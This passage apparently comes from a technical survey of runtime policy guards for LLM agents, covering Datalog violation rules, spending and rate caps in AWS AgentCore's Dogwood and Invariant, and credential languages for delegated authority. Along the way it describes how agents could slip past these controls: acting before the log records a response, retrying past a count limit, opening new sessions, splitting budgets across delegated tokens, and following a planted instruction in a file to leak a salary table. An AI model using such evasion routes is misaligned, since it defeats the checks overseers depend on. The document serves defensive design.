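Amazon makes the application responsible for waiting. AWS generally advises waiting for an earlier response, and its notes on single-use approvals add that developers should also wait until the log has recorded it, shortly after the call completes. A short gap remains because the application can see the response arrive but not when the log records it. Acting too soon only causes a refusal if a rule requires an earlier response, but it gets the action permitted if a rule forbids that action because of an earlier response. An attacker who controls the agent therefore gains by not waiting. FORGE's approach is safer here because the delay does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

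Even a complete log may list unrelated events in an arbitrary order. If one sub-agent reads the salary file while another answers a customer, whether `leak` fires depends on which entry reaches the log first. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines three-valued verdicts that are the same for any two logs that differ only in the order of independent events. In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the formula. Datalog rules achieve much the same if they follow the edges of FORGE's event graph instead of comparing log positions.

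### Rules without negation and the CALM theorem

Distributed databases have the same problem, since each machine holds part of the data and messages between machines can be late. According to the CALM theorem (consistency as logical monotonicity), machines can compute a query without coordination, and still reach the same final answer whatever the order and delay of their messages, exactly when the query is monotone. A query is monotone if adding facts never removes an answer, and computing it without coordination means that no machine has to wait for assurance that the others have sent everything. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured the result in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche then proved a version of it for a formal model of such networks.

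Datalog without negation is monotone, so a late fact can never cancel a mark derived by the `tainted` rules. If the office assistant and two sub-agents log to three servers, each server can apply these rules to the facts it has and pass on what it derives. The `leak` rule can be evaluated the same way if the staff list is complete before the run and does not change, because `not staff(A)` then behaves like a fixed table of outsiders.

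The servers must fix an event's position when the event happens. If they number events on arrival, a salary read that happened before the email but arrived after it gets the higher position, and `R < S` fails permanently.

Under monotone rules, new facts cannot retract a violation that has already been derived, but they can lead to one that had not been derived before. If no server has derived `leak` for a candidate email, this means only that the facts so far do not show a leak. Releasing the call on that basis applies negation, which FORGE's decision rule states explicitly as the condition `not deny(A)`. A guard that allows whatever it does not forbid must therefore synchronize before every release, even if none of its violation rules contains `not`.

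If a guard refuses emails by default and a rule permits those with a matching approval, the guard can release an email as soon as its approval appears. No later fact can make that release wrong, so missing facts only cause delay. This no longer holds if approvals can be revoked or expire after one use, because the guard must then establish that no revocation or earlier use exists. Rules that cap a count also require the guard to establish that no relevant facts are missing.

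### How to record a refused call

When a guard refuses event 8, the trace has to show that the agent proposed the email and that it was not sent. If `call(8, send_email)` stays in the database as an ordinary call, a guard that refuses an action whenever there is a violation anywhere in the trace would find `leak(5, 8)` at every later check and block the rest of the run. A refused email to Dana could also use up her approval. Deleting the call avoids these problems, but then an auditor cannot see the attempt, and no rule can react to an agent that keeps trying.

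A better schema adds a fact for each decision:

```
released(6).
refused(8, "no approval for this recipient").
sent(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), released(S).
```

Rules on spending or single-use approvals can then use `released`, while a rule that hands control to a person after three refusals can use `refused`. Recording the release as a fact also avoids the condition `not refused(S)`, which would hold briefly between the proposal and the guard's decision.

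Dogwood's event types make a similar distinction. Only authorised calls produce request events, so a refused transfer does not count towards a limit on requests. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after a policy denies a balance lookup. Refusals and tool failures produce the same kind of error event, so an outage at the bank would also trigger the ban.

The refusal message also belongs in the trace, because the agent reads it and it may influence what comes next. If the converter stores that message as the output of the refused call, the rules must distinguish it from a real result. Suppose the guard refuses the read of salaries.csv at position 4 and event 5 is the refusal message. The rule for `sensitive_read` still matches event 5, and `leak` then blocks outside email by an agent that never saw the table. Adding `released(C)` to the conditions for `sensitive_read`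 prevents this.

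## Counting, sums and time windows

Once the trace records which calls a guard released, rules can limit the number of those calls or the total money they move. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of a runaway agent that places dozens of trades in a loop, where each trade would pass a check on its own and only the total is dangerous. Rules about totals use aggregates, which are counts, sums, minimums or maximums over all the facts that match a condition.

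### What rules can count without aggregates

For a small limit, ordinary variables are enough. One rule in Invariant Labs' documentation reports three calls to `check_status` by declaring three variables and joining them with arrows. In Datalog it would be:

```
retry_loop(C) :- check(A), check(B), check(C), A < B, B < C.
```

The comparisons keep the rule from matching one call three times. A limit of k calls takes k conditions and k − 1 comparisons, so a limit of 100 makes a rule with 199 parts, and an engine that tries every combination of events slows down sharply as k grows. Rules that build on one another are much shorter:

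```
span2(A, B) :- check(A), check(B), A < B.
span3(A, B) :- span2(A, M), span2(M, B).
span5(A, B) :- span3(A, M), span3(M, B).
span9(A, B) :- span5(A, M), span5(M, B).
```

Each line after the first joins two chains at a shared call, so eleven lines reach 1,025 calls. Changing the limit still means rewriting the rules, and sums are harder to express. An agent could exceed a $5,000 cap with one large transfer or with 5,001 transfers of a dollar each, and the rules would need a case for every number of transfers in between.

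Non-recursive rules cannot detect that a run contains more emails than approvals, because neither number has a fixed limit. For example, no first-order formula with three nested quantifiers can distinguish a run of eight approvals followed by eight emails from a run of eight approvals followed by nine. The proof reuses the game for the mail filter's toggles. When the challenger picks an approval, the responder picks the same one in the other run, and among the emails the responder plays as before. The same argument works for formulas with more quantifiers if the runs are longer. Joins on recipients don't help, since every approval and email could have Dana as the recipient.

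The recursive `spare` rules can express this limit. With counts, written here in the notation of the Datalog engine Soufflé, it takes one rule:

```
deny(S) :- candidate(S), call(S, send_email),
           E = count : { released(X), call(X, send_email) },
           A = count : { output(_, _, "approved") },
           E >= A.
```

With two approvals on record, `E` is 0 when the agent proposes its first email, 1 at the second and 2 at the third, which the rule denies. If the rule counted all earlier proposals instead of released emails, then after another approval there would be three proposals and three approvals, and the rule would deny the next email too. The agent would need two new approvals to send one email.

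### Recursion through a count

Stratified aggregation requires an engine to finish computing a relation before any rule may count or add up its rows, so no relation can depend on itself through an aggregate. Without that requirement, the rules may not have a single result. Suppose Ann and Ben review candidate actions and each has one waiting. Ann gets the email at position 8 if Ben has exactly one item, and Ben gets it if Ann has exactly one:

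```
ann(3).    ben(5).
ann(8) :- N = count : { ben(_) }, N = 1.
ben(8) :- N = count : { ann(_) }, N = 1.
```

If Ann gets the email, she has two items and Ben has one, which satisfies both rules. Giving it to Ben instead also satisfies them. An engine that applies both rules in the same round gives the email to both, so each has two items and neither assignment is justified.

Some recursion through an aggregate is harmless, and a spending limit may need it. Suppose an agent may pay at most $5,000 to any one corporate group. One company controls another if it and the companies it controls together hold more than half the shares:

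```
stake(X, Y, X, N) :- shares(X, Y, N).
stake(X, Y, Z, N) :- controls(X, Z), shares(Z, Y, N).
controls(X, Y) :- stake(X, Y, _, _),
                  T = sum N : { stake(X, Y, _, N) }, T > 50.
```

Say Alpha owns 60% of Beta and 30% of Gamma, and Beta owns 25% of Gamma. The rules first derive that Alpha controls Beta. Beta's stake in Gamma then counts towards Alpha's, raising it from 30% to 55%, so Alpha controls Gamma too. Stakes are never negative, so new facts can only raise a sum, and a sum above 50% stays above it.

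Ross and Sagiv generalised this in *Monotonic Aggregation in Deductive Databases* (1992). If adding facts or raising totals can only lead to more facts or higher totals, the rules have a unique smallest result, even when a relation depends on itself through a sum. *Extending the Power of Datalog Recursion* (2013), by Mazuran, Serra and Zaniolo, instead replaces exact counts in recursive rules with the condition "at least K". With four matching facts, the condition holds for K = 1 to 4, and a fifth fact adds K = 5 without invalidating the others, so ordinary bottom-up evaluation still works.

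Neither approach covers the cap itself, since a total under $5,000 may later exceed that amount. The engine has to finish computing `controls`, then add up the payments to each group and compare the sum with the cap.

### Invariant's count

Invariant's `count` block replaces the chain of variables:

```
raise "Stuck in a loop" if:
    count(min=3):
        (call: ToolCall)
        call is tool:check_status
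```

The rule allows two calls and fires on the third. In one of Invariant Labs' sample traces for a similar rule, an agent allocates one virtual machine and then requests two more in a single message. A monitor that accepts or rejects whole messages rejects both requests, which leaves the agent with one machine although the rule allows two.

The block also accepts a maximum. The table compares the rule above with a version that has `count(min=2, max=10)`, as the agent keeps calling:

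| Calls to `check_status` so far | `min=3` | `min=2, max=10` |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Violation | Violation |
| 10 | Violation | Violation |
| 11 | Violation | None |

Later calls can only raise the count, so a rule with only the minimum gives a stable verdict. Adding the maximum makes the verdict unstable, because the eleventh call removes the violation. If the application leaves refused calls in the log, a guard with this rule refuses the second to tenth calls and lets the eleventh run, which rewards the agent for persisting.

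Invariant Labs' published rule with these numbers avoids the problem, perhaps by accident. It picks any call as `call1` and counts the calls after it. In a run of twelve calls, eleven follow the first, which is over the limit, but ten follow the second, so the rule still fires. Its message describes a "Repetition of length in [2,10]", but the rule fires on three or more calls, with no upper limit.

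An upper limit on a count is safe if every counted event comes before the event being judged. For example, a rule can deny an email when fewer than two lookups precede it, because later lookups don't change that count.

The events in Invariant's documented data model have no timestamps, so `count` covers the whole trace and cannot express a rate. None of the documented rules sums amounts.

### Dogwood's count and sum

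Amazon's Dogwood has counts, sums and time windows. One of AWS's examples forbids a transfer when the number of transfer requests in the last five minutes exceeds three. The count includes the request under review:

| Time of request | Requests counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1 | Allow |
| 9:02 | 2 | Allow |
| 9:03 | 3 | Allow |
| 9:04 | 4 | Deny |
| 9:06 | 3 | Allow |

By 9:06 the first transfer has left the window. The refused transfer does not count because it produced no request event. If it did count, the total at 9:06 would be four, and an agent that kept retrying could keep itself blocked indefinitely. The limit still permits 36 transfers an hour, so a rule writer may want to add another rule with a longer window.

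A budget rule has the same form but adds up an argument. This one caps transfers at $5,000 in 24 hours:

```
forbid (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
        resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer"::request{
            eventResource: resource, input.amount: a } && tp(t))))
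    == spent && spent > 5000
};
```

The variable `a` takes the amount of each matching transfer, and `tp(t)` records which event it came from, so equal amounts from different events count separately. A Datalog relation that stored only amounts would hold one row for two transfers of $1,000, and its sum would be $1,000 instead of $2,000.

The choice between > and ≥ determines whether a transfer that exactly reaches the limit is allowed. AWS's budget example denies any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so after two transfers of 1,000, a third is denied, but a transfer of 999 is allowed. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses a cap that applies only above $50,000, so a transfer that brings the total to exactly $50,000 is allowed.

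AWS's post on a private banking agent shows how a cap can add up the wrong values. The agent may trade at most $60,000 per session. According to the accompanying table, trades of $15,000 and $22,000 pass, and AgentCore should deny a further $30,000 trade because it would bring the total to $67,000. But the printed rule adds up the `cost` argument of requests to `get_market_price`, the tool that looks up prices, instead of the trade amounts.

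The rule is also a `permit`, and the post has other permits for the same trades, including one that requires only a price lookup in the last 30 seconds. An agent over the cap could still trade by satisfying that one. A cap written as a `forbid`, like the examples in AWS's documentation, applies regardless of what the other rules permit.

### Requests and responses

The choice between request and response events decides whether a cap survives parallel calls. For InfoQ's three transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap, the table shows the total that the rule finds at each decision if the author writes `::request` or `::response`:

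| Transfer | Requests | Responses, calls in parallel | Responses, one call at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $6,000, denied | $0, allowed | $4,000, allowed |

If the agent makes the transfers in parallel, none settles in time to be counted, so the agent moves $6,000. Summing responses also fails when the agent waits for each transfer, because the total leaves out the proposed transfer, which has no response yet. Adding its amount to the sum would fix the sequential case, but the total for each parallel transfer would still be only $2,000.

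Summing requests works because AgentCore handles at most one authorization request per session at a time, so each decision can include the requests it has already authorized. However, a transfer the bank rejects still counts against the budget. Subtracting error events does not fix this, because Dogwood also records an error when a policy denies a call. Suppose two transfers of $2,000 each have gone through and the policy denies a third. The requests total $4,000 and the errors $2,000, so the adjusted total drops to $2,000 and the agent's next attempt passes. The events have a request identifier that could separate failed transfers from denied ones, but AWS does not list it among the fields that a condition can use.

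### Distinct people and separate sessions

Another AWS example permits an action after at least two qualifying events. The documentation warns that `count` counts events, so the rule would accept two approvals from the same person. In Datalog, a relation that keeps the approver and drops the position solves this, because a relation holds each row only once:

```
approver(D, W) :- approval(P, D, W).
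enough(D) :- approver(D, _),
             N = count : { approver(D, _) }, N >= 2.
```

`approval(P, D, W)` means that person `W` approved document `D` at position `P`. If Ann approves twice, `approver` has one row for her and `enough` does not hold. The open-source version of Dogwood has an operator for distinct counts, `count_distinct_within`, but AWS's documentation for AgentCore lists only `count` and `sum`. AgentCore also identifies a session by both the user's identity and the session identifier, so an approval Ben gives under his own login would not appear in Ann's session.

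The opposite error, overcounting, occurs when a relation has more than one row per event. The `sent` relation has one row per recipient, so an email to Dana with a copy to Ann counts twice. Counting rows suits a limit on how many people an agent contacts, but a limit on emails should count positions.

Limits in AgentCore also apply only within a session, and the caller chooses the session identifier. An agent that can open new sessions could make three transfers in each of ten sessions, and no session's count would exceed three. AWS therefore warns that its rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Changing a temporal policy also ends the session, so an application can lose its totals even when nobody is trying to evade the limit. AWS launched rate limiting in the gateway alongside temporal policies, according to its *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single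 action*. A monetary cap could instead use the bank's ledger, which records every transfer from the account regardless of session.

### Windows and counters

Dogwood's windows slide with each request. A $5,000 limit over a sliding 24-hour window prevents an agent from spending $5,000 at 23:59 and another $5,000 two minutes later, which a limit of $5,000 per calendar day would allow. But a sliding window cannot implement a budget that renews on the first of the month. Windows tied to the clock are on Dogwood's roadmap, but AgentCore's 24-hour maximum would still rule out a monthly budget.

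A supervisor can keep a counter instead of searching the log. *ContrAgent*, the supervisor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), stores session counters in its state, along with the event history and a table of context values. A single counter is enough to enforce a limit on the whole session. A sliding window also requires the time of each call, so that the supervisor can subtract calls that have left the window.

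Each of these choices can change the verdict on the same log. Suppose the cap is $5,000 in 24 hours. The agent transferred $1,000 in a session this morning. In the current session, one transfer of $2,000 has completed, another of $1,000 is awaiting a response, and the guard has refused a third of $2,000. The agent now proposes to transfer $1,500.

| What the total includes | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
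| Completed transfers in this session | $2,000 | Allow |
| The above and the transfer awaiting a response | $3,000 | Allow |
| The above and the proposed transfer | $4,500 | Allow |
| The above and this morning's transfer | $5,500 | Deny |
| The above and the refused transfer | $7,500 | Deny |

If the proposed transfer goes ahead and the pending one succeeds, $5,500 will have left the account, so a spending cap should apply to that total. The total should omit refused transfers, because otherwise a single refused request for $6,000 would use up the whole day's budget. A limit on password guesses has to count refusals, because it is meant to stop failed guesses.

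## Datalog languages for delegated authority

The office assistant's query for unapproved emails treats any output that reads "approved" as an approval, whoever produced it. Since the 1990s, security researchers have studied how a system should decide whose statements to accept. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy named this problem trust management.

As Li and Mitchell explain in *Datalog with Constraints*, a requester sends a trust-management service credentials, which are statements that other parties have digitally signed. The service checks whether these credentials and its own access rules together authorize the request, without keeping a central list of users and their permissions.

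Li, Mitchell and Winsborough's *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* gives the example of a bookshop that offers students a 15% discount. The shop doesn't know who the students are, and their university has no interest in the discount. In older credential systems such as KeyNote, the university would have to pass on each shop's discount to each student or manage a separate key for every group. In Datalog, the shop needs one rule, which gives the discount to anyone the university identifies as a student.

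### Binder and a chain of statements

In *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002), every party has its own Datalog program and a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key signs statements, and the public key verifies them and serves as the party's name. When a program imports a signed statement, Binder puts the signer's name and the word `says` in front of it, so the statement has no effect unless a local rule refers to it.

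Suppose Ann uses the office assistant, which hands the reading of vendor.txt to a sub-agent called `reader`. The first four statements below are the file server's own, and the last three arrive as credentials. Short names stand in for the keys:

```
1  employee(X) :- hr says employee(X).
2  may_read(X, F) :- employee(X), shared(F).
3  may_read(Y, F) :- may_read(X, F), X says may_read(Y, F).
4  shared("vendor.txt").
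```

5  hr says employee(ann).
6  ann says may_read(assistant, "vendor.txt").
7  assistant says may_read(reader, "vendor.txt").
```

When `reader` asks for the file, the server derives:

| Step | New fact | Statements used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `employee(ann)` | 1 and 5 |
| 2 | `may_read(ann, "vendor.txt")` | 2 and 4, with step 1 |
| 3 | `may_read(assistant, "vendor.txt")` | 3 and 6, with step 2 |
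| 4 | `may_read(reader, "vendor.txt")` | 3 and 7, with step 3 |

The steps also record who authorized what, from HR to Ann to the assistant to the sub-agent. Binder reduces to ordinary Datalog by treating the speaker as an extra column in each relation.

Rule 3 accepts a grant only from someone who already has the permission. If the planted instruction in vendor.txt leads the assistant to sign a grant for salaries.csv, the server ignores the grant, even if Ann can read the file herself, because she never gave the assistant access to it. An assistant that logged in with Ann's password would have got the salary table.

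### Why Datalog, and why without negation

Datalog suits services that must evaluate credentials written by strangers, in whatever order they arrive, because its evaluation always terminates and gives a single result. Some rival languages could not guarantee termination. *SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) mentions a proof that the evaluation algorithm of XrML 2.0, a language for digital media licences, might never finish.

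Most of these languages leave out negation because the requester usually supplies the credentials. Suppose the file server's first rule were:

```
employee(X) :- hr says employee(X), not hr says suspended(X).
```

Rules without negation are monotone, so a requester never gains access by withholding a credential. If a rule instead granted access to employees who are not suspended, Ann could send the credential showing that she is an employee and leave out the one showing that HR suspended her. Li and colleagues add that negation would require complete information, which is hard to collect from independent organisations. A guard that writes the trace itself does not have to collect it from others, which is why FORGE can refuse a call when the trace records no approval.

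The drawback is that credentials cannot revoke one another. DeTreville considers giving statements short lifetimes, requiring fresh copies, or having rules check a record of whether a statement is still valid. SecPAL, Becker and colleagues' language, filters out revoked credentials before it evaluates a request. After a revocation, a permission remains in force if another chain of statements supports it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same behaviour in VERA, a system where a shared agent stays accessible as long as one independent authorization path remains.

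SecPAL allows `not` in the service's final query, which runs after all recursion has finished. In one example, a bank manager may authorize a payment only if they did not initiate it. This is safe because the bank's own software records who initiated each payment. Another SecPAL example lets a person read a file unless a statement forbids it. If that person holds the prohibition as a credential, they can withhold it.

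### Narrowing a grant

The RT languages organise permissions by role. Each role belongs to one party, and only that party can define its members. The following credentials, adapted from Li and colleagues, let a shop recognise students at universities it has never heard of:

```
Shop.student      <- Shop.university.stuID
Shop.university   <- Board.accredited
Board.accredited  <- StateU
StateU.stuID      <- Alice
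```

Under the first line, anyone who holds a `stuID` from an entity the shop regards as a university counts as a student. The board names StateU as a university and StateU names Alice as a `stuID` holder, so Alice counts as a student.

One member of the family, RT^D, lets people delegate the use of a single role. Ann could let the assistant act for her as an employee but not as payroll manager. Li and colleagues had in mind a user's session that starts a process, which then starts another process on a different machine. A user, an assistant and a sub-agent form the same kind of chain.

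Roles and plain Datalog values cannot easily describe "every file under this folder", because the folder may hold any number of files. Li and Mitchell therefore let facts contain constraints, such as a path prefix or a range of numbers. In their example, A lets B connect to machines in stanford.edu on port 80 from time t1 to t3, and lets B pass on any part of that permission. B then grants D access to cs.stanford.edu on any port from t2 to t4. If t1 < t2 < t3 < t4, the rules derive that A permits D to connect to cs.stanford.edu only on port 80 and only from t2 to t3.

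As in Soufflé, arithmetic in constraints can keep evaluation from ending. Conditions on folder paths avoid this problem because, for any two of them, either one implies the other or they conflict, so combining them never creates a new condition. Cassandra, another language built on Datalog with constraints, leaves the choice of constraints open, and that choice affects whether evaluation ends and how fast it runs. According to Becker and colleagues, a policy for electronic health records needed constraints that made evaluation in Cassandra intractable.

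SecPAL instead restricts where variables may appear. Every variable in a constraint must get a value from the rest of the statement before the engine checks it, so the engine tests only concrete values. The rule "Alice can read x if x matches file://docs/*" breaks this requirement because nothing else in it gives x a value. A policy writer can grant Alice read access to the folder and have the service's query test whether the requested file is inside it.

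### How deep delegation may go

Rule 3 in the file server's program is recursive, so `reader` could pass the file on to another agent, and that agent to another. SecPAL makes this a choice. `can say0` lets a party make a statement but not hand on the right to make it, while `can say∞` sets no limit:

```
FileServer says Ann can say∞ x can read vendor.txt
Ann says Assistant can say0 x can read vendor.txt
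Assistant says Reader can read vendor.txt
```

These statements let `Reader` open the file. If the assistant then says that `Reader` can decide who else reads it, the server disregards `Reader`'s choices, because Ann did not let the assistant delegate that decision. To allow an exact number of further delegations, a policy author nests `can say0` that many times. SecPAL can also restrict who delegates without limiting the length of the chain, for instance by requiring every delegator to have a company email address.

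Suppose the assistant says that anyone who is a helper can read the file, and that `Reader` decides who is a helper. In XrML and the earlier Datalog-based language Delegation Logic, this indirect delegation bypasses the depth limit. SecPAL prevents this by applying the limit to every step that supports the assistant's statement. Becker and colleagues report that Binder, RT and Cassandra cannot control re-delegation at all.

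Even SecPAL's limit on delegation chains counts only signatures. If a sub-agent asks the assistant to authorize a third agent and the assistant signs, the chain still meets Ann's limit. An agent misled by a planted instruction may sign whatever the instruction specifies.

These languages evaluate statements but leave the exchange of messages to ordinary code, where programming errors can undermine the policy. The slides of *Logic in access control* credit DKAL to Gurevich and Neeman. A later version of the language also specifies the exchange as an executable protocol.

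### Biscuit tokens

Biscuit is a working credential format that embeds Datalog. It descends from macaroons, tokens whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Macaroon restrictions are plain bytes, so each application has to design its own way to encode and test them. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives this as the reason for choosing a logic language. Macaroons also rely on a shared secret, so any service that can check one can forge one, a problem Biscuit avoids by using public keys.

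A token is a chain of signed blocks. The issuer signs the first, and each holder can append another but cannot remove one. Ann's grant could look like this:

```
Block 0, from Ann's system:
  right("vendor.txt", "read");
  right("report.txt", "read");
  check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-01T12:00:00Z;

Block 1, from the assistant:
  check if resource("vendor.txt");
  check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-01T10:00:00Z;
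```

The file server adds facts about the request, such as the file and the current time, and every check in every block must succeed. `reader` can open vendor.txt at 9:50, but at 10:30 the second block's time check fails. Requests for report.txt fail at any time. `reader` also cannot gain access to salaries.csv by appending `right("salaries.csv", "read")`. According to the Haskell library's description on Hackage, facts and rules in a block cannot affect earlier blocks.

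The language has since gained support for blocks signed by third parties, which the Rust library's source on Docs.rs lists under version 3.2, so a manager's approval could be included in Ann's token. Version 3.3 added `reject if`, which refuses a request when a pattern matches. A holder cannot remove a block, and so cannot drop such a condition, but the condition is useful only if the facts it looks for come from someone else. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts the project, which released version 6.0.0 in June 2025.

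### Tokens for agents

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds an identity protocol for agents on Biscuit. A person or system signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth (three by default). Each agent that delegates work appends a block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason. The last agent can add a block that reports its result and cost, though nobody has to verify that report.

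A token with five delegations took 0.745 milliseconds to verify in Rust and occupied 2,448 bytes. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash in which one agent delegated to another, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to an average of 2.7 seconds.

AIP also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, 100 in each of six categories. An ordinary signed token rejected the attacks in four categories, but accepted delegations that exceeded the permitted depth or gave no reason, because it has no fields for either. The test therefore shows that AIP enforces its own rules, but provides little evidence about what an agent might do within them.

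The signatures establish only who wrote each block. A block that claims wider permissions can carry a valid signature, so the Datalog check has to reject it. The narrowing of permissions, which Prakash calls a cryptographic guarantee, therefore depends on a service that runs the check.

The budget is also only a per-token ceiling, and the verifier keeps no running total. In Prakash's walkthrough, a user allows 500 cents and the first agent passes 100 to a specialist. If the first agent gave ten specialists 100 cents each, every token would be valid and the specialists could spend 1,000 cents in total.

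AIP's default profile uses four fixed Datalog templates, for tools, budget, depth and expiry, and needs neither recursion nor joins. Prakash recommends this profile because a malicious token could otherwise contain rules that exhaust the verifier's processor. Under the most permissive profile, evaluation stops after 1,000 iterations. *InterSAGE* (2026) drops Datalog, so narrowing a grant means intersecting two sets and checking a signature. The two methods are equivalent for a list of tools. Datalog is worth using when a condition connects several facts, for example that a file must belong to a project on which the delegating employee works.

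Other recent designs keep the chain and change the credentials:

| System | How it limits delegation between agents |
|---|---|
| *SentinelAgent* (2026) | The chain must begin with a human user, and each token contains a hash of its parent and a description of the task |
| *CAPMAS* (2026) | Agents narrow macaroons, so one that handles projects does not inherit its user's access to HR records |
| *AgentCap* (2026) | A rule must permit one type of agent to delegate to another, and the service rechecks every link for revocation on each request |

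*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds broad agreement that delegating authority should preserve the delegation chain, narrow the permissions at each step, tie them to a task and leave an audit record. It cautions that this agreement rests on a few early sources.

### Credentials and the order of events

Credentials alone would not stop the leak in the example run if Ann had allowed the assistant to read salaries.csv and to email outsiders, because each call would carry a valid grant. According to Prakash, tokens cannot prevent misuse that stays within the granted permissions. DeTreville acknowledged in 2002 that Binder could not express actions or state, such as a licence to play a film twice. Cassandra has rules for how a policy changes over time, and SecPAL can check the clock, but neither represents a run as an ordered sequence of events. Bounded Agents, a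 system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, adds session history and budgets to reject forbidden combinations of actions.

These languages are also hard to apply to the text an agent reads. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points out that languages such as Binder and SecPAL start from a structured statement with a known speaker, while a software package's description is unsigned prose. The planted instruction in vendor.txt is also unsigned prose. A converter can record that the vendor's file contains the instruction, but once the assistant acts on it, the assistant signs the resulting request.

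Violation queries can still use credentials to decide whose approval counts. Let `approved(P, W, A)` record that person `W` signed an approval for recipient `A` at position `P`:

```
may_approve(W) :- hr says manager(W).
approval(A, P) :- approved(P, W, A), may_approve(W).
```

The `cleared` rule is unchanged, but an approval that the agent signs for itself no longer clears an email. Like the staff list, HR's statements need dates if they can change, and the author must decide whether `W` has to be a manager when `W` signs or when the email goes out.

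## What violation queries cost to evaluate

Before releasing an email, the guard must join the approvals with HR's list of managers while the agent waits. It repeats this work for every action, over a trace that keeps growing. According to database theory, how fast the evaluation time grows depends on whether the rules grow along with the trace.

### Fixed rules and growing rules

Data complexity measures how evaluation time grows with the database when the rules stay fixed. Combined complexity lets both grow. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012) trace the distinction to a 1982 paper by Moshe Vardi. The standard results are:

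| Rules may use | Data complexity | Combined complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conditions in a single rule (a conjunctive query) | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Negation but no recursion (a first-order query) | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Recursion (Datalog) | Polynomial | EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, PSPACE contains problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME contains problems solvable in at most exponential time.

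Conjunctive queries are in NP because anyone can check a proposed match with one lookup per condition. They are NP-complete because a long rule can encode a hard search. Suppose a company wants an alert when three sub-agents have all messaged one another:

```
group(A, B, C) :- msg(A, B), msg(A, C), msg(B, C).
```

For k agents, the rule needs k(k − 1)/2 conditions, and finding such a group is the clique problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

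*Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems* (2024) explains that first-order queries can be evaluated in polynomial space because an evaluator can try every choice of events while storing only one current position per quantifier. This can take time exponential in the length of the formula. Evaluation is PSPACE-complete because quantifiers can alternate between "for every" and "there is", like the moves of two players, and deciding who wins such games is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

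Krötzsch (2015), in *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages*, derives both upper bounds for Datalog from one procedure. The engine replaces the variables in each rule with every combination of values, then derives facts from the resulting variable-free rules in linear time. A rule with k variables over n values has n^k variable-free copies, which is polynomial in n but exponential in k. The matching lower bound uses rules that simulate a Turing machine. Longer rules can use more positions as digits, so they can count exponentially many steps.

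Recursion also makes queries harder to speed up with more processors. A fixed first-order query takes constant time given enough parallel processors, but fixed Datalog rules can express problems that are complete for polynomial time, which theorists believe cannot be parallelised efficiently.

A company's policy usually stays the same during a run and is much shorter than the trace, so data complexity seems the right measure. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (*On the Complexity of Database Queries*, 1997) object that "polynomial" here means n^q, where n is the size of the data and q is the length of the query, and that this is impractical for large n even when q is small. They prefer algorithms that run in time f(q) · n^c, where c does not depend on the query. They report a proof that, for Datalog in general, the query's size must appear in the exponent. That proof uses relations with a growing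 number of columns, whereas `tainted` has one column and `depends` has two.

### Three calls in a trace of 800

Suppose a rule reports an upload that follows a read of a secret file, which in turn follows a visit to an outside web page:

```
exfil(A, B, C) :- fetch(A), secret(B), upload(C), A < B, B < C.
```

A trace of 800 tool calls contains 800 × 799 × 798 / 6 = 85,013,600 triples of calls in chronological order. An engine that tries ten million triples a second needs 8.5 seconds to check them all. Traces without a violation take the longest to check, because the engine can stop early only if it finds a match.

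In a live check, the upload has to be the candidate action, so the 800th call requires trying only 318,801 pairs of earlier calls. Over the whole run, these checks cover the same 85,013,600 triples. A guard that searches the entire trace again at every call tries about 17 billion triples.

Most of this work is unnecessary, because each condition concerns a single call. An automaton with three states can decide the rule in one pass of 800 steps. It moves to the second state at the first fetch, moves to the third at the next secret read, and reports every upload after that. It can also store where it entered each state, which gives a reviewer one example of a fetch and secret read for each reported upload.

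A rule author can get much of the benefit by splitting the rule:

```
armed(B) :- fetch(A), secret(B), A < B.
exfil(C) :- armed(B), upload(C), B < C.
```

Once the engine has derived `armed(B)`, it no longer needs the position of the fetch. Each rule has two variables, so the engine tries at most 319,600 ordered pairs per rule, or 639,200 in total, which is 133 times fewer combinations than before.

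The automaton itself is a monadic program:

```
seen(P) :- fetch(P).
seen(Q) :- seen(P), next(P, Q).
armed(Q) :- seen(P), next(P, Q), secret(Q).
armed(Q) :- armed(P), next(P, Q).
exfil(Q) :- armed(P), next(P, Q), upload(Q).
```

Gottlob and Koch proved that monadic Datalog on trees, and therefore on words, takes time linear in the data and in the program, because each event has only one successor. Choosing `P` determines `Q`, so each rule has at most 800 variable-free copies instead of 640,000, and the five rules have 3,996 in all. This shortcut isn't available on arbitrary databases, where the combined complexity of monadic Datalog is NP-complete, according to *Queries with Guarded Negation* (2012).

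The same arithmetic applies to taint rules. In the extreme case where each of 800 events has an edge from every earlier one, the recursive rule for `depends` has 85,013,600 matches, one for each ordered triple. A rule that passes taint directly along the edges has at most 319,600:

```
tainted(E) :- edge(D, E), tainted(D).
```

FORGE's median decision time of 0.19 milliseconds shows that such growth need not cause trouble in runs of benchmark length.

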